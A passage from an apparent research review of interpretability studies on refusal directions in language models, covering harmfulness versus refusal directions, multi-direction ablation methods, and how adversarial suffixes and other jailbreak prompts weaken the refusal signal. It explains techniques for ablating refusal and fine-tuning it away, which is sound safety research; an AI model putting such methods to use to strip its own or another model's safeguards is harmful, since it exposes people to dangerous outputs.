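Activations at the prompt-end position can group by refusal and still carry information about harmfulness. Cosine similarity to a group's centre mainly reflects the largest differences between groups, but a trained classifier can detect a smaller one. Kwon trained a classifier on prompt-end activations to score harmful prompts near 1 and harmless prompts near 0. Harmful prompts averaged 0.98. The alarming but harmless prompts, of which the model refused 59%, averaged 0.23. Even if the prompts it didn't refuse all scored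 0, the refused ones would have averaged only about 0.38. Activations at this position therefore still distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that the model is likely to refuse.

### Steering with each direction

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction from the instruction-end position and a refusal direction from the prompt-end position, and added each to the activations of harmless requests. Both caused refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harmfulness affects whether the models refuse, but is not always enough on its own to cause a refusal.

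Both directions come mainly from the same two groups of prompts, refused harmful and answered harmless, and differ only in where in the prompt they are taken from. The two-by-two design helped test what the positions encode but was not used to extract the directions. A project could improve on this by computing H and R from the mixed groups, as in the simple model above, and checking whether they match the directions from the two positions.

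In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of around 0.1. Zhao and colleagues call this low compared with how similar requests were to the refusal direction, which averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones. But 0.1 is still well above the roughly 0.016 typical of unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

A single average also hides large differences between layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction on Llama 3.1 8B with 300 prompts from AdvBench and 300 from ordinary conversations in UltraChat. The two directions were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in the late layers, about 20 to 28. Layer 12 is also where Arditi and colleagues' procedure selected the refusal direction for the earlier Llama 3 8B. If the two models are similar in this respect, most replications use a direction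 from near the layer where harmfulness and refusal are hardest to tell apart. A learner should report the cosine at every layer, since someone could support either conclusion by choosing a suitable layer.

The choice of token can matter even more. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. A harmfulness direction from the end of the request had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token. When both directions came from the request itself, the similarity was 0.977 on standardised activations. Reblitz-Richardson notes that these two directions were computed from overlapping prompts, which makes their agreement "close to tautological".

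### The reply inversion test

Since both directions cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which registering a request as harmful and refusing it lead to different outputs. They put the request in a statement of what a user wants to do, then asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

Without any intervention, the right answer for a harmless request is "No". If adding a direction makes the model represent the request as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the direction only promotes the words of a refusal, the answer should stay "No", because "No" sounds more like a refusal than "Certainly" does.

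On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed answers to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No". Subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly" and did not lead to "No" on harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues saw similar patterns with other wordings of the question and on Llama 3.

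The paper shows these results as curves across layers and prints exact rates only for a related experiment on Qwen2. That experiment used harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, for which the unaltered answer should be "Certainly". Subtracting a harmfulness direction computed from the same category changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases at the best layer, compared with 52% for a direction averaged across all categories. The paper gives no matching rate for the refusal direction in this category. In another test on harmful requests, adding or subtracting the refusal direction at the request's own tokens left the rate of "No" close to zero.

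That last result matters because the main comparison added the two directions at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, to change how the model processed the request without altering the question. The refusal direction had little effect there, so they added it to every token, including the question and the closing template tokens. With equal placement, the harmfulness direction still changed the answers and the refusal direction barely did, so the conclusion does not depend on the difference in placement. But the experiment doesn't show what the harmfulness direction would do if added to every token.

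Zhao and colleagues do not report a random-direction control for this test. Random damage could move a two-way answer towards 50%, though it would not easily produce "No" in 100% of cases. Reblitz-Richardson later ran a similar test, in which adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. Zhao and colleagues' test covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it would be worth repeating on them with the same control.

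### Whether "No" counts as a refusal

Zhao and colleagues call the share of "No" answers in this test the "refusal rate". In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that a model that says "No" is answering the question rather than declining to. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, it doesn't cause refusal in this test, which might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal at all.

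The authors confirmed that the rate counts "No" answers. They said that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction may work shallowly by promoting refusal words, whose meaning depends on the context. They expected that without the two prescribed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer similar to "No". They agreed that producing refusal words is worth distinguishing from declining to answer.

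The objection does not affect the evidence about the harmfulness direction, because the answer for a harmful request is "Certainly", and a vector that only promoted refusal would not produce that answer.

The prescribed answer format is a bigger problem for the claim that the refusal direction encodes surface-level refusal signals. A harmless request gets "No" anyway, so the same answer after steering could mean that the direction promotes "No" or that it has no effect in this format. The second possibility is realistic. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, although it lowered the probability of refusal when the model could answer freely. A prescribed format can apparently bypass much of the direction's usual effect.

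When the refusal direction was subtracted, harmless requests tended to get "Certainly", which is some evidence that the direction affects the answer. If the direction measured harmfulness, subtracting it should have left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal direction is not simply a measure of harmfulness therefore survives the objection. The direction could still be a mixture in which a strong push towards or away from "No" hides a weaker harmfulness component. Such a push is more likely because the direction is added right up to the token that produces the answer.

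A second question with the opposite meaning would separate these explanations. All of the wordings that Zhao and colleagues list use "Certainly" for harmful and "No" for harmless. One could also ask whether the request is safe, with "Certainly" for safe and "No" for unsafe. For a harmless request, the predictions are:

| Effect of adding the direction | "Could this cause harm?" | "Is this safe?" |
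|---|---|---|
| Request registers as harmful | Certainly | No |
| Model favours the word "No" | No | No |
| No effect | No | Certainly |

Each explanation predicts a different pair of answers. The experiment needs only harmless prompts and one-word outputs, so it is safe and takes little compute. Scoring should include a separate category for replies that decline to answer, which the reader would have counted as refusals.

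### Risk categories, jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues used CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions sorted by type of risk, to extract both directions separately for each category. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. The same general pattern held in the other two models, although Llama 2's harmfulness directions were more alike.

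These differences affected behaviour. In the reply inversion test on hateful and violent requests, subtracting the direction for adult content produced "No" in 100% of cases, matching the category's own direction. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning produced "No" in only 32%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models represent different kinds of harm in different ways. Topic is a simpler explanation for part of this, because the political campaigning direction is the difference between prompts about campaigning and a general set of harmless prompts, so it reflects politics as well as harm. Using harmless prompts on the same topic as each harmful category would separate the two. The refusal directions are less prone to this problem because they come from a template token that is identical in every prompt.

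Zhao and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts that used machine-optimised suffixes, persuasive rewordings or role-play templates. Persuasion sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative. The suffixes and templates generally turned the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Chua and colleagues also found that effects varied across three other types of jailbreak. One lowered only refusal, one lowered only harmfulness, and one lowered both. The second case is hard to reconcile with any account in which the prompt-end refusal signal alone determines the reply, because the model complied although that signal was present.

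Harmful fine-tuning provides a comparison that the two-by-two design can't, because the requests stay the same and only the model's behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This is good evidence that the score at the instruction-end position is not just an early sign of refusal. The fine-tuning was light, though, and more extensive training might change the score too.

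A result in the appendix complicates the account of the prompt-end position. In the fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues took the mean activation on harmful requests that the model now answered and subtracted the mean activation on answered harmless requests. Since the model answered both groups, the difference should be H under the simple model, with no refusal in it. But adding it to harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the refusal representation survived the fine-tuning. If so, the model still produces a refusal signal that no longer determines its reply, and whether a model refuses is an unreliable label for what its activations contain. The result would also fit a prompt-end direction that encodes some harmfulness.

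Zhao and colleagues cite one finding that favours their interpretation. *COSMIC* (2025), an earlier paper on selecting refusal directions, took the difference in activations at the prompt-end position between harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses. That difference may not cause refusal effectively, though it should if the position mainly encoded harmfulness.

### Tests on newer models

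The largest of the newer tests gives Zhao and colleagues mixed support. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) extracted a harmfulness direction from Google's Gemma-4-31B at the instruction-end position. Karne then measured 647 harmful requests along this direction, each in three wordings from indirect to blunt, using the standard deviation of a pool of benign prompts as the unit. Depending on the wording, the average was +3.1 to +4.9 for requests the model refused and +1.2 to +1.5 for those it answered. For 284 requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in a softer one, the softer wording scored 2.4 lower on average, although the intent was the same.

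At the instruction-end position, answered and refused requests of equal harm scored clearly differently. This could happen even if the position encoded only harmfulness. Refusal may depend on the score, so that the model answers low-scoring requests more often. Selecting requests by whether the model answered them would then be enough to produce the gap. The score also depends on how explicitly a request states its aim, so it is an imperfect measure of harm as a person would judge it.

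A similar separation between the directions appears in multi-turn conversations. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They found that the harmfulness directions at the end of the user's message were only weakly aligned with a direction at the end-of-turn token that separated successful from failed attacks. This second direction is a proxy for refusal, since an attack can also fail because the model gives a harmless answer. They ran no steering experiments.

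Other evidence suggests that the usual difference-in-means direction encodes some information about harm. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added a harmful-minus-normal direction to Gemma-2-9B-IT on prompts about the model itself, where its refusals normally have nothing to do with dangerous content. Words about content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16. A direction that encoded only the act of refusing would not be expected to change the grounds for refusal. However, the direction could still be tied to the stock refusals that models learn for harmful requests, without representing the harm in the request.

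Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure how much of the harmfulness representation feeds into refusal, using 42 matched pairs of requests on OLMo-3-7B. Swapping activations between the two requests in a pair changed an internal measure of refusal, and swapping only the component along a single harmfulness direction reproduced about a third of that change. This is consistent with the model first representing harm and then using that representation to decide whether to refuse, though most of the input to that decision came from elsewhere. OLMo-3 refuses few requests, even severe ones, so the experiment tested the internal measure more than actual refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on a broader range of moral content, and the proportions probably differ between model families.

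## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in the 13 models they tested. They did not show that it is the only such direction, and researchers have since found many others. Discussions of the "dimension" of refusal often run together three claims that need different experiments:

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Several different directions can each control refusal | Ablate and add each direction alone, and report the cosine similarities between them |
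| The directions act independently | Ablate one direction and measure the other at every later layer |
| Removing several directions does more than removing one | Ablate them together and compare the result with the best single direction, at the same cost in general ability |

An example shows why researchers need to compare joint removal with the best single direction. Suppose an activation has components a and b along two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 4. It refuses a harmful prompt with a = b = 3. Ablating either direction lowers the sum to 3, so the model answers. Adding 5 along either direction to a harmless prompt with a = b = 0 makes the model refuse. For a more blatant prompt with a = b = 5, ablating either direction leaves a sum of 5 and the model still refuses, but ablating both makes it answer.

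If no later layer mixes the two components, all three claims are true here, yet refusal depends on a single number, the sum a + b. This sum is proportional to the activation's component along the diagonal between the two directions, so ablating the diagonal alone makes it zero for every prompt. Refusal can therefore have several effective, independent directions and still be controlled by one.

Some papers use "dimension" for quantities that are irrelevant to all three claims. A vector is one direction no matter how many large coordinates it has. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has four equal coordinates, but rotating the axes can turn it into (1, 0, 0, 0). When *Refusal Steering* (2025) sorted the coordinates of one steering vector by size, found that they shrank gradually, and concluded that refusal is spread across many dimensions, it was still describing a single direction.

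*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that needless refusals required more principal components than refusals of harmful requests to cover 80% of the variance in activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A set of prompts on more varied subjects would also require more components, whether or not the subject affects refusal.

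### Searching for directions with gradients

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector r of length one, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted r by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁L(ablation) + λ₂L(addition) + λ₃L(retain)

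The three losses closely match the measurements Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidate directions: the effect of ablating the direction on harmful prompts, of adding it on harmless prompts, and of ablating it on harmless prompts, where the output should hardly change. But a gradient search can find directions that no average of activations would produce.

The gradient search found directions with fewer side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 55.8% to 47.8%, while ablating the direction found by gradient search lowered it only to 51.4%. Across seven models, the accuracy loss was about 40% smaller on average. Part of the TruthfulQA drop in the 2024 study therefore probably came from the particular vector used rather than from removing refusal.

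Wollschläger and colleagues then optimised several perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ together, so that every mixture of them would also control refusal. The mixtures form a concept cone:

r = c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ, with no coefficient c below zero

For two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The coefficients can't be negative because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusing. At each training step, the researchers sampled vectors from the cone, applied the three losses to the samples and to the basis vectors, and made the basis vectors perpendicular again.

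They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test each cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and ablated each one separately. The weakest vectors became less effective as the number of dimensions increased, and in smaller models this happened at fewer dimensions. This may be because larger models have more room for separate directions. For example, activations have 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

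This is strong evidence that many directions can each control refusal. But each test removed one direction and left the rest of the cone in place, so the result does not imply that suppressing refusal requires removing five directions. In the example with a + b, the whole quarter-plane between the two directions is a concept cone, even though refusal depends on a single sum.

Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they generated by ablating or adding the difference in means. The search may therefore have favoured directions that work through the same mechanism.

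The directions are not fully interchangeable, however. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. This suppressed refusal more often than keeping the best of the same number of replies sampled with a single direction. The advantage disappeared with larger numbers of samples, as chance variation between replies came to outweigh the differences between directions.

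### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v does not immediately change the component along r:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

Ablating v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged only at the layer where the ablation takes place. A later layer can read the component along v and write something along r. Suppose that an activation has a component of 2 along v and 1 along r, and that a later layer adds half of the v component to the r component. Normally the r component rises to 2. If v is ablated first, the layer has nothing to add and the r component stays at 1, half its normal value.

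Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an interaction. They used their gradient search to find a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, then ran 128 harmful prompts and measured how strongly the last token's activation aligned with each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction reduced the activation's alignment with the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They penalized such changes during the search and found several directions that were nearly independent by this measure. Ablating any one of them suppressed refusal more effectively than ablating a random vector, but the directions found later tended to have weaker effects.

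The criterion covers only ablation, harmful prompts and the last prompt token. It also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism later in the model. In the earlier example, components a and b don't affect each other, but whether the model refuses depends on their sum.

When the researchers ablated more of the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell steadily, but it took four to suppress refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Further directions brought smaller gains. Jointly ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement.

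This pattern fits a model that adds up several partial contributions. It is weaker evidence that refusal needs more than one direction, because the comparison used the difference-in-means direction instead of the best single direction a gradient search could find.

### A separate average for each kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked for different directions by varying the reason for refusing. They formed 11 categories of request from four public datasets. Six covered safety and content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests beyond the model's abilities or requests that treat it as a person, and two covered requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last covered harmless requests that models tend to refuse. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones.

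On Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were very similar, at 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Repeated estimates of a category's direction from different prompts had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so the differences between categories are not just sampling noise.

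The typical similarity of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it could arise without any shared refusal component. Ten of the 11 directions share the same pool of benign prompts. If the mean activations for two categories and the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions are the sides that meet at the benign mean, and the 60-degree angle between them gives a cosine of exactly 0.5.

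Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own baseline. Each of their 213 sets contained four requests on the same topic: one the model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and a minimally edited, answerable version of each. Across three models and a fine-tuned version of each, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This is better evidence for a shared component, although choosing that layer gives the highest possible figure.

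Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This restates the cosine between them, because two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.75 each have a component of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94, along that line.

#### Steering along the 11 directions

Joad and colleagues next added each direction to activations while the models processed 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. They had selected the prompts so that, without steering, the models refused half of each group. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones, whichever direction was added. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B showed broadly the same pattern, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. The researchers conclude that all the directions act as one shared control, with nearly the same trade-off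 between refusal and over-refusal.

At that strength, the models refuse almost everything, so the directions have little room to differ. At about a third of the strength, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful prompts under every direction, but it refused anywhere from 38% to 82% of benign ones. The safety directions mostly caused more over-refusal than the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests. The paper notes in an appendix that the near-identical results are a high-strength limit. On Llama, though, the trade-offs were similar even under weak steering, with refusal rates of 46–60% on harmful prompts and 30–34% on benign ones. The results support the general pattern of a shared control, but "nearly the same" is too strong for Gemma at moderate strengths.

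The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave for refusing, which a count of refusals would not show. On 25 harmful prompts, the direction from requests that treat Gemma as a person made it cite its limits as an AI in every refusal. The direction from incomplete requests mostly made it say that it did not understand, and most safety directions made it cite harm or ethics. The contrast was less clear on Llama.

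#### What remains after ablation

On Gemma, however, ablating any one of the same 11 directions stopped at most about 14% of refusals across the mixed categories, and ablating most of them stopped almost none. A direction that is very good at causing refusal can therefore be nearly useless for removing it.

Geometry may explain this. Suppose refusal depends on the component along u, and r has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with u. Adding r at a strength of 100 raises the component along u by 30, which may be enough to cause refusal. But if the activation's refusal signal lies along u, ablating r removes only 0.3², or 9%, of it. A direction can therefore pass an addition test much more easily than an ablation test, so researchers who report only addition results will tend to find too many refusal directions.

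Ablating a single safety-derived direction worked much better in another test. Before ablation, Gemma refused all 47 test requests in each category. Afterward, it refused none of those about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% of ambiguous requests, unsupported requests and requests that treat it as a person. Joad and colleagues infer that these refusals depend on additional components.

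That may be so, but some of these requests are impossible to fulfil. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, whatever one removes from its activations. The classifier that scored the replies also counted some requests for clarification as refusals. The remaining refusals could therefore come from correctly assessing the task. Ablating the safety direction and a category's own direction together would be a more direct test.

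Joad and colleagues also tested directions built from equal numbers of prompts from all 11 categories, which stopped 27–46% of refusals on average. They report 69.5–87.1% for these directions, depending on the model, but their appendix lists those figures under other selections of prompts, in two cases for the best of five random draws. Some mixtures clearly work across categories, but the result depends heavily on which prompts they contain.

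### Rocchetti's test of repeated projection

Elisabetta Rocchetti tested joint removal in a project for BlueDot Impact. Rocchetti (2026), in *Removing refusal in LLMs*, asked whether a method that removes several directions would erase refusal more cleanly than ablating the difference in means. The method, iterative nullspace projection, comes from earlier work on removing gender bias from language representations. It has four steps:

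1. Train a linear classifier to tell activations on harmful prompts from activations on harmless ones.
2. Remove the component along the classifier's weight vector, which is the direction it uses to separate the two groups.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier can separate the groups, and combine all the removals into one projection matrix P.

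Rocchetti compared five interventions on Gemma 2B, Yi 6B, Qwen 1.8B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B:

- ablating the difference in means;
- adding or subtracting the difference in means;
- applying the full projection P;
- "flipping" the activation, which reverses the sign of every component that P would remove;
- adding or subtracting the first classifier's weight vector, rescaled to the length of the difference in means.

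Three of the seven metrics concerned safety: refusal of harmful prompts, unsafe replies as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 2, and refusal of harmless prompts. The other four concerned general ability: perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on two collections of text, and accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC. Rocchetti ranked the candidates for all the methods by similar criteria, so that no method would benefit from a better selection procedure.

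The full projection generally removed refusal, but did not consistently do better than ablating one direction. It also raised perplexity in Qwen and Yi, the two models in which it most clearly reduced unsafe replies compared with ablation. The apparent gain in safety may therefore only reflect damage to the models.

Flipping was worse. It sharply raised perplexity in Gemma and Qwen, and Gemma produced repeated text that the safety classifier counted as safe. Rocchetti had expected flipping to move harmful prompts into the harmless region, but reflecting a component through zero doesn't necessarily do that. If harmless prompts have an average component of 1 and harmful ones 3, flipping turns 3 into −3, which is further from 1 than 3 is.

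The first classifier's direction steered every model except Qwen about as well as the difference in means did. Rocchetti concludes that refusal is "genuinely low-dimensional" and that the later directions add more noise than signal.

The results show only that the extra directions found by this method did not help on these five models. The method can pick up any difference between harmful and harmless prompts, including topic and phrasing, and includes no test of whether a direction affects refusal. It can also fit noise, because when activations have more coordinates than there are training prompts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set, even with random labels. Its later directions are therefore likely to be useless even if other useful directions exist. Wollschläger and colleagues found some useful ones by optimising directly for control over refusal.

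Rocchetti's stated limitations support the same conclusion. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method is sensitive to the number of classifiers and how strongly they are regularised, and the project may not have used the best settings. Rocchetti scored refusal using keywords, and the selection procedure ignored how interventions at several layers affect each other. The most useful of Rocchetti's proposed next steps is to remove only the first few directions. Measuring refusal and general ability after removing one, two, three or more directions would test joint removal much better than comparing one direction with the full set.

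### Reading directions from a nonlinear classifier

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura et al., 2025) reports that removing several related directions together suppressed refusal more than removing one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports a similar result with a method that takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the concept cone search.

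RFM-AGOP stands for recursive feature machine with average gradient outer product. It starts with a classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations but, unlike a linear one, can have a curved boundary. At each prompt's activation, one computes the gradient g, the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. One then averages the outer products of these gradients:

M = average of g gᵀ over all prompts

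The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the score changes most. M would contain only one direction if the classifier were linear, because the gradient would be the same everywhere, but with a curved boundary the gradient differs from prompt to prompt and M contains several. The algorithm uses M to redefine the distance between activations, giving more weight to directions along which the score changes more, and then refits the classifier. After a few rounds, the leading eigenvectors span the refusal subspace.

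Winninger tested four Qwen3 models and Qwen2.5 7B, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and structure, and measured the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. On Qwen3 8B, this share was 0.07 after ablating the difference in means and 0.20 after ablating the first RFM-AGOP direction. It rose to 0.62 with three directions and 0.73 with five. The model's MMLU score stayed about the same, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But on Qwen3 1.7B, the share was already 0.73 after ablating one direction, and ablating three did not increase it.

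Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. Results on the largest model, Qwen3 14B, support this only weakly. Five directions reached just 0.19, and general ability fell. Refusal may have still more dimensions, or the method may have found the wrong directions. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but the method uses activations from before that reasoning begins. If refusal is determined later, those activations may not be good for finding the right directions.

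Ablating random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models, but this is a weak control for the reasons given earlier. A more serious concern is that only the first direction reliably caused refusal when Winninger added it in Qwen3 8B. The second caused refusal on some prompts but soon produced nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. By Arditi and colleagues' standard, which requires both ablation and addition to work, only the first is clearly a refusal direction.

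Joint removal can also help when there is only one true direction and each estimate of it is slightly wrong. If an estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction u, ablating it leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of a signal along u. If a second estimate is equally accurate but has an unrelated error, ablating both leaves only about 10%. A project on joint removal should therefore check whether a better estimate of one direction would work as well.

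### One control and a richer representation

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the number of directions directly. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably induces and suppresses a behaviour, where using fewer works less well and using more adds little. They extracted one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of prompts by three standard methods, and counted an intervention as successful only if the reply was coherent.

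For harmful requests, one direction was enough on both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. All three extraction methods produced an effective direction on Qwen, but principal component analysis did not produce one on Llama. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean difference before computing directions, while the other two methods keep it, so those two may have produced nearly the same vector.

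Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Ablating the safety directions hardly suppressed these refusals. Ablating five directions extracted specifically for general refusal had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry.

The failure may have simpler explanations. The general directions were taken from the ends of completed replies, where the activation may represent having refused rather than the decision to refuse. A model that refuses because the prompt told it to is also following an instruction, and there is no strong reason to expect this to depend on the same mechanism as safety refusals.

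Most of these findings are compatible if the model represents many features of a request but combines several of them into one tendency to refuse. Those features might include the type of harm, missing information or a lack of knowledge. Adding a vector that contains any of them can strengthen that tendency, which is why many directions would induce refusal. Each vector also carries its own content, which would explain why Gemma gave different reasons when Joad and colleagues steered it along different directions. If one direction captures most of the tendency, ablating that direction can be enough to suppress refusal, as in most of the small models that Rocchetti and Wang and colleagues tested.

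Son and colleagues propose a version of this account, in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Their classifier results fit the idea of a common component with separate additions. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The safety classifier may have relied more on what the two kinds of refusal share.

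The account would fail if some refusals did not depend on the common tendency. Suppose the model refuses whenever a or b alone is greater than 4. Ablating the direction for a would then stop the refusals that depend on a and leave those that depend on b. The instructed refusals, and the refusals of unsupported and incomplete requests that survived ablation in Gemma, might be of this kind.

A learner could test this on prompts that a model still refuses after ablation of the best single direction found by any method, including gradient search. If also ablating a second direction stops such refusals on new prompts without further loss of ability, and no better single direction does the same, there is good evidence that more than one direction controls refusal in that model. If a better single direction does stop them, the first estimate was inaccurate.

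## What adversarial suffixes and other jailbreak prompts do to the direction

Jailbreak prompts change only the text a model receives, but like ablating the refusal direction, they can make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. A natural follow-up is to measure whether they also lower the component that ablation removes. They generally do near the end of the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the model also stops representing the request as harmful.

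### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one three times: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, because any added text gives the model more tokens to attend to, which might itself weaken refusal.

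The cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction was measured at each layer, with 128 harmless instructions for comparison. The similarity was high for the harmful instructions alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

To find out where the drop came from, they used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. An activation x at a late layer is the token's initial embedding e plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added, so its component along the refusal direction r is a sum too:

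r·x = r·e + (r·output of each head) + (r·output of each MLP)

Each term is the projection of one component's output onto the direction. The method counts only what a head writes directly, so it doesn't count a head's influence on refusal through changes to the input of a later layer.

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads whose outputs had the largest projections onto the refusal direction on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote much less along the direction than they did with no suffix or a random one. They also attended more to the suffix and less to the request, which normally received most of their attention.

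A shift of this kind could explain the drop, because a head's output is an average of information from the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Suppose a head would contribute 5 along r if it attended only to the request, and 0 if it attended only to other tokens. With 80% of its attention on the request, it contributes 4. If that share falls to 30%, it contributes only 1.5, even though the request has not changed.

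Arditi and colleagues observed both the shift in attention and the drop in the component along r, but didn't test whether the shift caused the drop. One could test this by fixing the eight heads' attention weights at their values from the random-suffix run and checking whether the component recovers. *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes a similar loss of attention to the unsafe parts of a request across several models and jailbreak methods.

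*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured each attention head's contribution to the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It used only pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak version, leaving 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 out of about 10,000 attack samples. Some early-layer heads contributed much less under attack, but some middle-layer heads contributed more than on the original request. The middle layers therefore kept a substantial component along the refusal direction even though the model complied.

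Each model has about a thousand heads, so sorting them by how they change under attack will almost certainly produce some that rise. But when Yin and colleagues removed the heads that rose, the middle-layer signal became much weaker, so those heads do help sustain it. Their result is hard to compare directly with the one on Qwen 1.8B because the models and jailbreak prompts differ. It does show that a drop at one layer or in eight heads may not describe the whole network.

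### Restoring the direction's normal value

A lower component along the refusal direction could be a side effect of a successful jailbreak prompt rather than the reason it works. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the drop matters by reversing it. They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and four types of attack: machine-optimised suffixes, rewordings by another language model, prompts found by a different kind of automated search, and a fixed set of hand-written templates.

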